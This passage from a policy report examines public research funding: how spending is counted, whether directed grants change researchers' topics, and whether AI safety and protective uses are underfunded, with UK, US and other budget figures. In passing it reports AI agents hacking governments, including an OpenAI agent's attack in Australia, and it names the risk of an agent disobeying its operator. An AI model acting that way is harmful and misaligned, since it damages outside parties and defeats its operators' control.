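Changes in counting methods can also look like changes in policy. NIH (2026) revised its calculations for fiscal year 2025 to reduce double counting among some funding sources, and says that some apparent decreases result from this revision. It recalculated the 2023 and 2024 figures for categories that changed by 2% or more. Anyone who compares the original 2024 figures with the 2025 figures may mistake the revision for a funding cut.

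Recent grants are also hard to count by category because NIH assigns its categories in bulk once a year, often months after making the awards. Grant Witness, a project that tracks grants the government has terminated, had to train its own model to predict the missing labels (*Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants*, 2026).

### Money promised and money spent

Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24* defines three measures of money used in American budget documents. Budget authority is the amount the law makes available to an agency, obligations are the agency's binding commitments, such as signed grants, and outlays are the cash it pays. An agency that signs a five-year, $10 million grant and commits all the money at once records $10 million of obligations in the first year, but may pay out only $2 million that year. Comparing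 one funder's obligations with another's outlays could therefore make the first funder look five times as generous.

US federal agencies have no standard, timely way of reporting what Congress has authorized and provided for AI. SCSP (2024), an American think tank, therefore had to draw on budget requests and other sources to study five years of federal AI funding. Requests can differ greatly from final funding, as they did for NIH and NSF in 2026.

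Even approved budgets may take time to become projects. In the OECD's data, government budgets for energy and environmental research rose by 29% in 2023, partly because of a large Japanese programme, but the share of project funding for these goals, which had risen in 2021, had returned to its earlier level by 2023. Similarly, a government could announce a large AI safety budget years before the grants appeared in a portfolio analysis.

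### How small errors inflate small categories

Even when everyone agrees on a definition, a classifier makes mistakes, and these matter most for small categories. Its sensitivity is the share of true members it finds, and its specificity is the share of non-members it correctly leaves out. Suppose that a funder has made 10,000 grants and 2% of them are for AI safety research. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give these results:

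| | Grants | Labelled as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 200 | 180 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The classifier reports a safety share of 6.7%, more than three times the true figure, and 73% of the grants it labels as safety are something else. The 5% error rate sounds small, but it applies to 9,800 grants. If *p* is the true share, the measured share is

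*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

With these error rates, a funder that paid for no safety research would still appear to devote 5% of its grants to it. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the measured share would rise by only a quarter, from 6.7% to 8.4%.

An analyst who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to calculate the true share. The health disparities figure shows how much the result depends on those rates. Nananukul and Kejriwal published no error rates, so the ones below are invented.

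| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the measured share is 5.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 10.5% |

Estimates for larger categories are more robust to classification errors. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a measured AI share of 15.9% would mean a true share of 12.8%, which is lower but leads to much the same conclusion.

Norway's research council has shown one way to limit the problem. The government asked it to report which of its projects help or harm the environment, so it trained a model to classify more than 6,500 of them. Two or three staff members first labelled 559 projects by hand. In about 20% of these, two of them strongly disagreed on at least one category, so even a model that matched human judgement perfectly would have produced uncertain labels. The council then adjusted the model so that it wrongly included about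 as many projects as it wrongly excluded, which keeps the totals about right even when individual labels are wrong.

For the imaginary safety portfolio, that balance would require a specificity of 99.8%, because the classifier misses 20 safety grants and so could wrongly include only 20 of the other 9,800. It would be easier to correct the count by reading a sample of the labelled grants. If an analyst checked 200 of the 670 and found that 54 were really about safety, the estimate would fall from 670 to about 180. Checking some of the rejected grants as well would help estimate how many safety grants the classifier had missed, but that sample would have to be much larger because so few of the rejected grants would be about safety.

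## Whether directed funding changes what researchers do

If a funder announces a large programme on AI for flood forecasting, its later grants will almost certainly include more work on floods. Some of that work may be new, but researchers might have done the rest anyway, perhaps under another name or with a company's money. Economists have tried to tell these cases apart, mostly in medicine and energy. Most of their studies find that money draws some researchers towards the chosen topic, but that it is expensive to attract people who do not already work on related topics.

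### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best-known estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which examines NIH's requests for applications, a form of directed funding. Most applicants enter NIH's open competitions instead. Myers used data on who applied to which call to estimate how much extra money scientists wanted before they would move away from their usual work.

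Myers explains in an online appendix that Congress sometimes asks NIH for research on a particular disease, and that NIH staff also use the calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. Gaps tend to form in subjects that don't appeal to scientists. Part of the price that Myers measured may therefore reflect scientists' dislike of the subject rather than its distance from their own work.

To measure distance, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers, using a method developed for finding related medical articles. For two documents *a* and *b*, the score is

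similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ*ⱼ* *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

where *w*(*j*, *a*) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. A topic gets a high weight if the document mentions it often and other documents rarely do. Two papers on the Zika virus therefore score as closer than two papers that merely both mention patients.

Myers used 20.2 million pairs of scientists and funding calls to estimate how a scientist's chance of applying changed with the money on offer and the similarity between their work and the call. The average chance of applying to any one call was about 1 in 1,800. A large budget also attracts rivals, which discourages some scientists and makes them look less interested in money than they are. Myers corrected for this by predicting how many others would apply, based partly on how close their work was to the call. In one version of the model, the correction raised the estimated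 effect of money by about 70%.

Even so, scientists wanted about four times as much expected funding (the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it) to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the amount at an extra $1 million a year. That distance is small: for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a close next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project about one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys.

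The scientists who respond to a funding call are mostly those whose work is already closest to its topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect on a scientist's response of being at the 80th percentile. Large fields have enough of these closely matched scientists for a call to rely on, but small fields soon run out of them.

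Suppose that 10 researchers work on AI for flood forecasting, and that each can expect $100,000 from an open competition. Another 10 work one standard deviation away and want four times as much. If the funder makes grants of $500,000 and cannot offer newcomers better terms, the two options are:

| | Existing researchers only | Existing researchers and newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 20 |
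| Expected funding per applicant | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Grants | 2 | 16 |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Total cost | $1 million | $8 million |

Doubling the number of applicants multiplies the cost by eight. The funder gets 14 more projects, but it has to accept four proposals in five, including some that a stricter panel would reject. It could keep the 20% success rate by making four grants of $2 million, but that might be more than a flood project can usefully spend.

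Redirecting AI researchers may cost less than redirecting biologists, whose equipment often costs more than $100,000 an item. A machine learning specialist can use the same computers for medical scans and river levels. But the specialist would still have to learn how rivers behave and find usable data, and an AI company may be offering a much higher salary. Myers's fourfold figure therefore suggests that redirecting AI researchers could be expensive, but funders can't use it to estimate the amount.

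Myers found that productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the higher cost. Once he controlled for the project and the applicant, winning either kind of grant raised the average journal impact of a scientist's later papers by about 7%. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), however, suggests that researchers who leave familiar areas may do less influential work, and it favours funding those already working on a topic. Both findings could be true if the scientists most likely to struggle with a new subject never apply.

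### Whether researchers stay with the new topic

A funder that wants to build a field needs researchers to stay in it after their grants end. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with directed grants changed their topics more than comparable researchers with responsive grants, but both groups tended to drift back towards their earlier topics after the funding ended. Myers (2024), in lecture slides titled *The Economics of Science*, reports that the changes persisted at NIH. NIH lets winners apply for continued funding, which may help explain the difference.

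The Research on Research Institute found no clear evidence that directed grants in Norway and Switzerland caused larger or more sudden changes than responsive ones. Its study, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, looked at everything the grant holders published. The papers that credited the grant had a more distinctive focus than the researchers' wider work, so a funder that judges a programme only by those papers will probably overestimate the programme's influence.

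The design of a funding call also affects how far researchers shift their work. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared funded American scientists with similar scientists outside the programmes. The funded scientists moved towards the subject of their grant, most of all under ARPA-E, which aims to attract newcomers to clean energy. They moved less under general NSF calls.

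Scientists who win a directed grant may already have planned to work on its topic, so a change in their research is not necessarily an effect of the grant. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) tested this using directed calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They compared winners, rejected applicants and researchers in the same fields who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate.

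Writing a proposal may have interested the rejected applicants enough to pursue the topic without the grant. If so, the call influenced research that the funder did not pay for. Or the applicants may have already been moving toward the topic, so the call changed little. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to settle which explanation is right. An AI funder could learn more by choosing randomly among proposals of nearly equal quality and tracking the funded and rejected applicants for several years.

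Research can also change direction after a funder has awarded the money. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists, nearly all of whom described the role of chance discoveries. Several mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to Covid-19. A grant's results may therefore be on a different topic from the one funded, and a funder that refuses all changes may lose some of the best results.

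### Old work under new names

Relabelling means describing existing work in a funder's new terms. A hydrologist who has fitted statistical models to river data for years can call the next proposal "machine learning for climate resilience". The project may deserve support, but the funder is paying for the same research as before and may report it as growth in AI.

No published study appears to have measured relabelling in AI proposals. The rapid growth in NIH's AI projects could come from new research, relabelled research or both. The nearest evidence concerns researchers who avoided certain words. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined American economists after the federal government flagged vocabulary connected with gender, race and the environment. It cites news reports that NSF staff used a closely related list of words to screen active grants in February 2025.

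About half of the U.S. decline in flagged vocabulary came from papers mainly about a flagged subject, which suggests that some economists changed what they studied. The other half came from papers on other questions, where an author could more easily drop a word without changing the research. Economists who acknowledged no federal funding also responded, although the restrictions did not directly apply to them. The 50–50 split cannot be applied to AI, because avoiding a forbidden word is different from adding a fashionable one. But it shows that word counts can mix changes in language with changes in research.

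Citations are a better test than abstracts of whether researchers have changed topic, because authors cannot alter them as easily. Madsen and Nielsen used citations to group papers into topics. An AI funder could compare the methods, data and references in a proposal with those in the applicant's earlier papers. If only the title and summary have changed, the project is probably old work. Public funders can relabel their spending too. The European Commission, for example, counted money from existing programmes towards its Apply AI strategy.

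### Whether public money displaces company research

Crowding out, which lowers additionality, occurs when public money pays for research that a company would have done itself, or makes private research more expensive. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E, arguing that private investors were better placed to fund such work. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) replied that the agency's money complemented private funding, because the companies it supported raised more private capital than other clean energy start-ups.

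That comparison is inconclusive because ARPA-E tries to pick promising companies that investors might also have liked. The evidence from patents has the same problem. Start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 patented at twice the rate of similar firms, according to UMass Amherst's *Cleantech Startups with Federal Funding Were More Innovative Than Others*. Companies funded by other government programmes did not have this advantage, so a government grant does not by itself make a company more inventive. ARPA-E may have supported its companies better or chosen better ones.

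*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses NIH's funding rules to get around the selection problem. Committees organized by scientific field score the applications, while institutes organized mainly by disease pay for them. NIH funds applications based on their rank within a committee instead of their raw score. The same score may put an application in the top 10% in one committee but only the top 20% in another. An institute that funds the top 15% would fund the application in the first case but not in the second. Some combinations of disease and scientific field therefore receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise.

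Azoulay and colleagues used these accidents to estimate that another $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more private-sector patents. According to Myers's slides, NIH funding also raises companies' total research spending, and more patenting in one area does not reduce patenting in another. This is good evidence against crowding out in medicine, where companies build on NIH's basic research. It is weaker evidence about grants to firms that are already developing AI products. ARIA, for example, cancelled its £18 million competition because it expected AI companies to develop much of what it would have paid for.

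Public money can also raise researchers' pay without producing much more research. Suppose that 1% higher pay brings *η*% more researchers into a field, and that total spending on their pay rises by *g*%. For small changes, the number of researchers rises by about

*g* × *η* / (1 + *η*) per cent

If spending rises by 10%, the number of researchers in the field grows by about 6.7% when *η* is 2 and 3.3% when it is 0.5. When *η* is zero, the whole increase goes to higher pay. For AI, *η* may be near the low end of this range for a few years, because training a specialist takes time.

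One way to increase research in a field is to train more people in it. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, examined cases in which Congress gave an energy technology more or less money than the Energy Department had requested. They isolated the part of the difference that requests and party politics did not predict. In their preliminary results, each additional doctoral dissertation on energy cost $3 million to $6 million of federal research funding.

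If the same price applied to AI and 70% of graduates joined companies, roughly the American share in 2020, each graduate who stayed outside industry would cost $10 million to $20 million. This is only an illustration, because AI training may cost less and graduates who join companies may still do valuable research. But a funder that wants more academics in AI safety or flood forecasting may have to fund academic jobs as well as doctorates.

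### Benefits that go elsewhere

Public research can have large effects without serving the funder's intended purpose. According to Myers's summary of work by Azoulay and colleagues, half of the patents that came from extra NIH money were for diseases other than the intended one. About 30% of NIH grants produced research that a private-sector patent later cited. Each dollar of NIH funding led to between $0.40 and $1.70 of drug revenue in present value. Those revenue figures leave out much of the benefit to patients, but they also don't subtract the cost of developing and making the drugs.

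Myers and another economist, Lauren Lanahan, also found large spillovers from the Energy Department's grants to small businesses. Some states add a bonus worth 25% to 100% of the federal award, so companies there receive more money for reasons that probably have little to do with their technology. One recipient, Subsurface Insights, began by working on a federal topic on monitoring contaminated ground and later supplied companies that store heat in underground water.

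AI methods probably spread between uses even more easily than drug research does. A technique for learning from a small number of medical scans might improve flood forecasts, and other researchers can often copy it from a paper or published code. This weakens the case for judging a grant only by its named application. Patents are also a poor measure of an AI grant's effects, since companies can use a published method without patenting anything or citing the grant.

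American research funding in the Second World War is a more dramatic example of lasting effects. Officials set medical research priorities with the military and paid for clinical trials and manufacturing as well as laboratory work. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received different amounts of wartime research money. They found that the contracts helped create local clusters of invention that lasted at least into the 1970s, and shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the government had funded.

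The wartime programme shows that a government can redirect research for decades, but it involved far more than a call for proposals, and the military was waiting to use the results. The programme is therefore a closer precedent for military AI than for flood warnings in poor districts, where the funder may also have to build the forecasting service.

### Judging missions before they finish

The European Union's research missions, which began in 2021, are a peacetime attempt to direct research towards public goals. They have 2030 targets for cancer, adaptation to climate change, oceans, soil and climate-neutral cities. An official press release on EUbusiness describes the missions as on track to meet their 2030 ambition. This is the programme's own forecast, and it does not show how much of any progress the missions caused.

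If a city cuts its emissions after joining, energy prices, national laws and the closure of a factory may also have contributed. An evaluator could compare the city with similar ones that applied but were not selected, as Mancuso and Broström did with researchers, but the European Union may have picked the cities that were already best prepared. Private money is no easier to attribute, because a bank might have lent to the city anyway.

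*EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (Science|Business, 2024) reports that the EU spent €600 million less on AI than planned because Horizon Europe started late. The auditors also criticized the EU's AI programme, which is separate from the missions, for a lack of performance indicators, of checks after projects ended, and of an accurate overview of the projects it had funded. Without that overview, nobody can reliably say what the money bought, let alone what would have happened otherwise.

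Defenders of missions argue that missions need longer than an evaluation cycle to show results. The history of the leukaemia drug Gleevec supports them. The drug reached patients in 2001, about four decades after scientists found the abnormal chromosome behind the disease, and an early review would have missed most of the benefit. But a long mission has a greater need for a recorded starting point and for checks that continue after individual projects end. In AI, there is also a risk that a long mission's target will become obsolete before its deadline.

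The European Commission wants to keep the missions in the next Horizon Europe, for which it has proposed €175 billion between 2028 and 2034 (European Court of Auditors, 2026). The Court plans to publish a report on the current programme's governance in 2027, which may be too late to change the design of the next one.

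## Whether AI safety research and protective uses are underfunded

AI safety research gets a small share of most public AI budgets, but it is underfunded only if the next pound would do more good there than in its present use. Some safety work probably passes this test, mainly work that companies have little reason to pay for. The case for more funding is weaker where companies would do the research anyway, or where more money would mostly raise researchers' pay.

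### Trustworthy AI at NSF

*Trust Issues* (2023), from the Federation of American Scientists, provides the most detailed estimate of safety's share of a research portfolio. It covers grants from NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The researchers searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, excluded grants that were not about AI and sorted the rest by their main aim.

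They counted four aims as "trustworthy AI": robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. A robust system stays reliable when given unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs.

| Main aim of the grant | Share of the directorate's AI money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, about 5% or 6% in 2022 |
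| All four together | Usually 10% to 15% a year |

The combined share had no clear trend, even though NSF and the White House increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI in their strategies. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a second or third aim raises the five-year share to about 18%.

The smaller figures are based on very few grants. If 70 of each year's 100 grants were really about AI, a 2% share would be one or two average-sized grants a year. Five years of data would contain about seven such grants, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The study also reports the rise in privacy's share inconsistently, as 0.1% to about 5% in its summary and under 1% to over 6% in its main text. Either way, the 2022 share probably represents about four grants, so part of the rise could be chance.

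NSF's programmes specifically for trustworthy AI received only about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of its nearly $800 million for AI. Most of the trustworthy AI grants must therefore have come from general calls, and an analyst who counted only the dedicated programmes would have missed them.

The definition of AI safety research matters as much as the sampling. Excluding fairness and privacy lowers the share to about 8%, and some of that went to problems such as making image recognition more dependable, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, which would also include research on harms such as misinformation, the share could exceed 15%.

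The sample ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and nobody appears to have published a newer count of the same kind. If the share is still 10% to 15%, the directorate's $342 million for AI in 2024 included roughly $34 million to $51 million for trustworthy AI.

### What governments spend on safety now

Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million in 2025–26, far more than its American or Canadian counterparts. It spends part of this on its own tests and research and part on grants. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also receive computing time.

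The project's £27 million combines public and private money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, several philanthropies, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Many of the winners come from outside AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and the physicist Eva Silverstein is working on more predictable ways to train models.

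The UK AI Security Institute also made 20 smaller grants for "systemic" safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. Each was worth up to £200,000, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, so the total was at most £4 million. The grants' subjects include AI risk training for union workers, privacy threats from wearable devices, and AI agents that operate computers. Only a few of the grants would count as safety research if the term covered only catastrophic risk.

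The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has since said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI's share was $10 million, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. NIST plans to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

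CAISI also spends money on work other than safety research. Its focus areas include spreading AI through the American economy, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). A larger CAISI budget might therefore pay for very little additional safety research.

Canada's AI safety institute has C$50 million over five years. The European Union publishes no total for safety research, although its AI Office has set aside about €9 million for outside help in evaluating models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with organizations like Britain's, including France and Japan. The number of institutes is a poor measure of the amount of research, since an institute can consist of a few officials who write guidance.

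The published figures give a rough annual total.

| Public source | Approximate amount a year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025–26 | 88 |
| NSF computer science grants for trustworthy AI, 2024, if the old share still holds | 34 to 51 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | 20 |
| CAISI, 2026 | 10 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 7 |
| Total | 160 to 175 |

This total underestimates the world's public spending because it leaves out the European Union, Japan, China and all defence agencies. But it also includes some testing, standards work and protective research that a strict definition of safety research would exclude.

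### Whether governments have overtaken donors

Comparing a government funding announcement with a donor's grants for one year can exaggerate the government's role in funding AI safety, because the announcement can cover several years of work. In 2023, for example, Britain promised £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Some observers think that government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy around that time, and such announcements give that impression.

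The annual figures do not support the claim for recent years. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Those commitments may run for several years, but even if Coefficient Giving paid out each year's commitments evenly over three years, it would pay about $500 million in 2026, around three times the public total in the table.

A narrower definition can reverse the result. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Coefficient Giving's grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in the year before the Alignment Project began. The project's initial £15 million, or about $20 million, is more than that but far less than the $168 million Coefficient Giving reports for 2024, a figure that also includes security and the growth of the field. Some of the £15 million came from donors and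 companies, so it is unclear whether governments were ahead even on the narrow definition.

The additionality of a government grant, or how much it adds to total spending on AI safety research, depends partly on who already funds the field. If donors pay for most of it, the grant may replace a donor's money. A donor committed to safety can then fund another safety project, but one who supports several causes may move the money to malaria or farm animal welfare.

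### Cyber defence and biosecurity

Protective uses of AI have recently received more new public money in Britain than safety research. The items listed in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) total £621 million. Biosecurity and cyber defence receive £295 million (48%), and the AI Security Institute receives £120 million (19%). The other third goes to purposes such as investing in British AI companies, designing chips and supporting local AI projects, so this package, at least, does not put commerce ahead of safety and protection.

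The largest protective item is £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Another £65 million will pay for better surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in model credits, computing, technical support and access to models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government therefore describes the lab as having up to £300 million, but only £100 million of that is public money.

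The case for public money is strong for vaccines against diseases that have not yet spread, because these vaccines have no patients to buy them and may never sell. Bryan and colleagues found too little work on vaccines even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when customers were certain. Additionality is therefore likely to be high. The social value is harder to judge because it depends on how likely a severe outbreak is and on whether AI speeds up the slowest step. If a model designs a vaccine in a week but testing and manufacturing still take a year, it has saved little time. The lab plans to work with Britain's medicines regulator on preparing for emergencies, which could help with those delays.

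Private customers already pay for a lot of cyber defence. A bank, for example, buys protection against hackers and keeps most of the benefit. Public money adds more when the likely victims cannot afford good protection, as with some hospitals and small water companies, or when a flaw is in software that thousands of organizations share. A company that finds such a flaw protects all the other users, but they have little reason to help pay for the search.

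HM Treasury describes two projects that share the British cyber money. A £70 million centre will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It resembles the case of shared software, but it will mainly deploy tools, so much of its budget may not be research. The other project, worth £60 million, will use AI agents to improve the country's defences and includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. The case for additionality is weakest for this fund, because security companies have paying customers and can often raise money from investors.

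American spending on cyber defence may be falling. MeriTalk reports that the White House's 2027 budget appendix includes a cut of about $360 million to CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks. The cut would apply to the whole agency, and most of its work is neither research nor specifically about AI. But a tool that finds flaws does little good unless somebody repairs them. If the agency loses the staff who help with repairs, extra money might do more good if spent on those staff than on another AI tool.

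Protective uses can also substitute for safety research. One company's safeguards against pathogen design don't cover another company's model, but detecting an outbreak early helps no matter which model the attacker used, and it helps against natural diseases too. But better detection would not stop an AI agent from disobeying its operator, so a government worried about loss of control still needs safety research.

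### What unfunded applications reveal

Both British grant programmes rejected most of their applicants, which advocates could cite as evidence of a shortage of money.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Funded | 60 | 20 |
| Share of applications funded | Under 8% | Under 7% |
| Shortlisted but not funded | 41 | 62 |

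Low success rates are common for AI funding of all kinds. The Genesis Mission, for example, selected less than 6% of its first applications, mostly for work on energy, physics and other sciences. A low rate in one field therefore doesn't show that it is more underfunded than others, so funders can't use it to decide which field to favour.

The number of applications also depends on the money available. Researchers may describe ordinary computer science as safety research when a new fund opens, or send the same proposal to several funders. A rejected project may go ahead with money from another source.

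The shortlists are more informative. For the Alignment Project, the institute's staff first checked every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical value and team ability. About 700 failed this check. The staff then helped the 101 shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals.

The average grant was £450,000. At that average, funding all of the roughly 740 rejected applications would have cost about £333 million more, and funding only the 41 rejected teams on the shortlist would have cost about £18 million. For the systemic safety programme, the 62 shortlisted but unfunded projects would have cost at most £12.4 million. So the fairly good projects known to have gone unfunded would have cost about £31 million in total, roughly a quarter of the extra £120 million that the institute has since received.

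Even that figure could be too high, because reviewers may have turned down some shortlisted projects for being poor. It could also be too low, because the institute may have kept its shortlists short knowing how little it could spend, and with a larger budget it might have found good projects among the other applicants. The institute could settle much of this by publishing the distribution of review scores. If the best rejected proposals scored almost as high as the weakest funded ones, another round of funding would probably be nearly as good as the first. A sharp drop in scores below the funding cutoff would suggest that the institute had already funded most of the good work.

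The institute has tried to identify projects that depend on its money. For another grant programme, opened in March 2025, DSIT (2025) promised to prioritise innovations that "would not be realised without this support". Reviewers can apply that criterion only roughly, but success rates and budget shares do not show at all whether a project needed the funding.

### Why companies may do too little safety research

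The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) argues that the AI industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, which makes it a good subject for public funding. Many of the workshop's participants already had NSF safety grants and could gain from larger ones, but their argument is a standard application of Kenneth Arrow's point that companies underinvest in research because they keep only part of its benefit.

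Suppose a new testing method would prevent £100 million of damage across the industry. A company with 30% of the market would prevent £30 million of that damage in its own products. If customers and bystanders would have borne half of the £30 million, the company saves only £15 million. The company will pay for the research if it costs less than £15 million, but society would gain from it at any cost below £100 million. If the cost falls between those two amounts, the research is worth doing, but the company will not do it alone.

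If the research in this example costs £10 million, the company has reason to do it anyway, so a grant may add nothing and waste public money. A government should therefore look for safety research that is expensive relative to any one company's gain, or whose results help competitors as much as the company that produces them.

Accidents in 2026 suggest that AI failures do harm outsiders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to AI agents that hacked governments, including an OpenAI agent's attack in Australia, where the government had to deal with a failure in a product it had not made. The incident is evidence that the problem is larger than previously estimated, but it doesn't show how much another research grant would reduce it. Public money may even make less difference after such an incident, because an embarrassed company has more reason to fix its agents.

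Independent testing is a clearer case for public funding. A company can pay for tests of its own model, but it has little reason to publish bad results or help outsiders find embarrassing ones. A public institute has more reason to do both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before their release. They also point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on the companies' goodwill, and more money can't change that. If a company withdrew access, extra testers would have much less to test, and a law requiring access might do more good than a larger budget.

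### Company spending and the supply of researchers

Large private budgets are a serious objection to the claim that safety is neglected. Reuters reported that Anthropic had more than $12 billion of operating expenses in 2025. If it spent 0.7% of that on safety research, it would match the AI Security Institute's whole budget for 2025–26. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams, so total spending on safety is probably several times larger than public spending alone.

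Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much they spend on safety. The companies do not publish comparable figures, and a team that stops a chatbot from giving wrong answers may count as safety or as ordinary product development. For a scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that a leading laboratory uses 5% of its computing for safety, but this number is not a measurement.

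Private spending also covers some kinds of safety research more than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews which safety research companies do and which they have an incentive to do. It advises governments and donors to consider the gaps in company research, but also how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm, and which institution is best placed to pursue it. It suggests, for example, that mechanistic interpretability may suit universities.

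A second objection is that safety research may lack people more than money. If total spending on researchers' pay becomes *S* times as large, and 1% higher pay attracts *η*% more researchers, then the number of researchers becomes

*S*^(*η* / (1 + *η*))

times as large. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If spending on pay across the whole field rose by as much, the result would be:

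| *η* | Number of researchers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as many | 3.3 times as high |
| 1 | 2.4 times as many | 2.4 times as high |
| 2 | 3.3 times as many | 1.8 times as high |

This exaggerates the problem, because the field's total spending probably grew more slowly and part of the money buys computing. But it shows why a large, sudden increase in funding is likely to produce less research per dollar than a gradual one.

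The AI Security Institute's recruitment is evidence on the other side. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while paying less than private companies, so some researchers will evidently accept lower pay for this work. But hiring someone from a company's safety team does not add a researcher to the field. The economists and physicists in the Alignment Project do increase the number of researchers, although their universities lose some of the research they would otherwise have done.

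### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. People who think faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe see less benefit in this kind of research.

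The objection applies most strongly to research that companies want. Customers value AI agents that follow instructions better, so companies will probably pay for a method that achieves this, and a project to develop one scores badly on additionality. It may also score badly on social value, because the method makes the agents more useful. Both problems are smaller for tests of dangerous behaviour, though developers can use tests to find and fix weaknesses that limit their models.

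Gan studies how a laboratory should divide its computing between customers, capability research and safety. In most of the cases he tests, committing in advance to a fixed safety share has little downside, even if nobody yet knows how well safety research works, but this no longer holds when safety research also speeds up capability. A public funder could therefore ask applicants how their results might make AI more powerful, and favor projects that would contribute little to this.

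The possible gain from safety research is so large that some funders will accept these problems. If a disaster would cost £100 billion, a £27 million programme, the size of the Alignment Project, pays for itself by lowering the probability of that disaster by 0.027 percentage points. To match the average return on public research, which DSIT values at £8 of net benefit per pound, the programme would need to lower the probability by about 0.24 points. If half of the research would have happened anyway, the required reduction doubles to nearly 0.5 points.

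No experiment could detect a change that small, so funders have to rely on judgement. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a disaster may easily believe that the programme would reduce it by half a percentage point. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% must reject the programme, because it could not remove more risk than exists. Budget data and success rates cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about how likely the disaster is.

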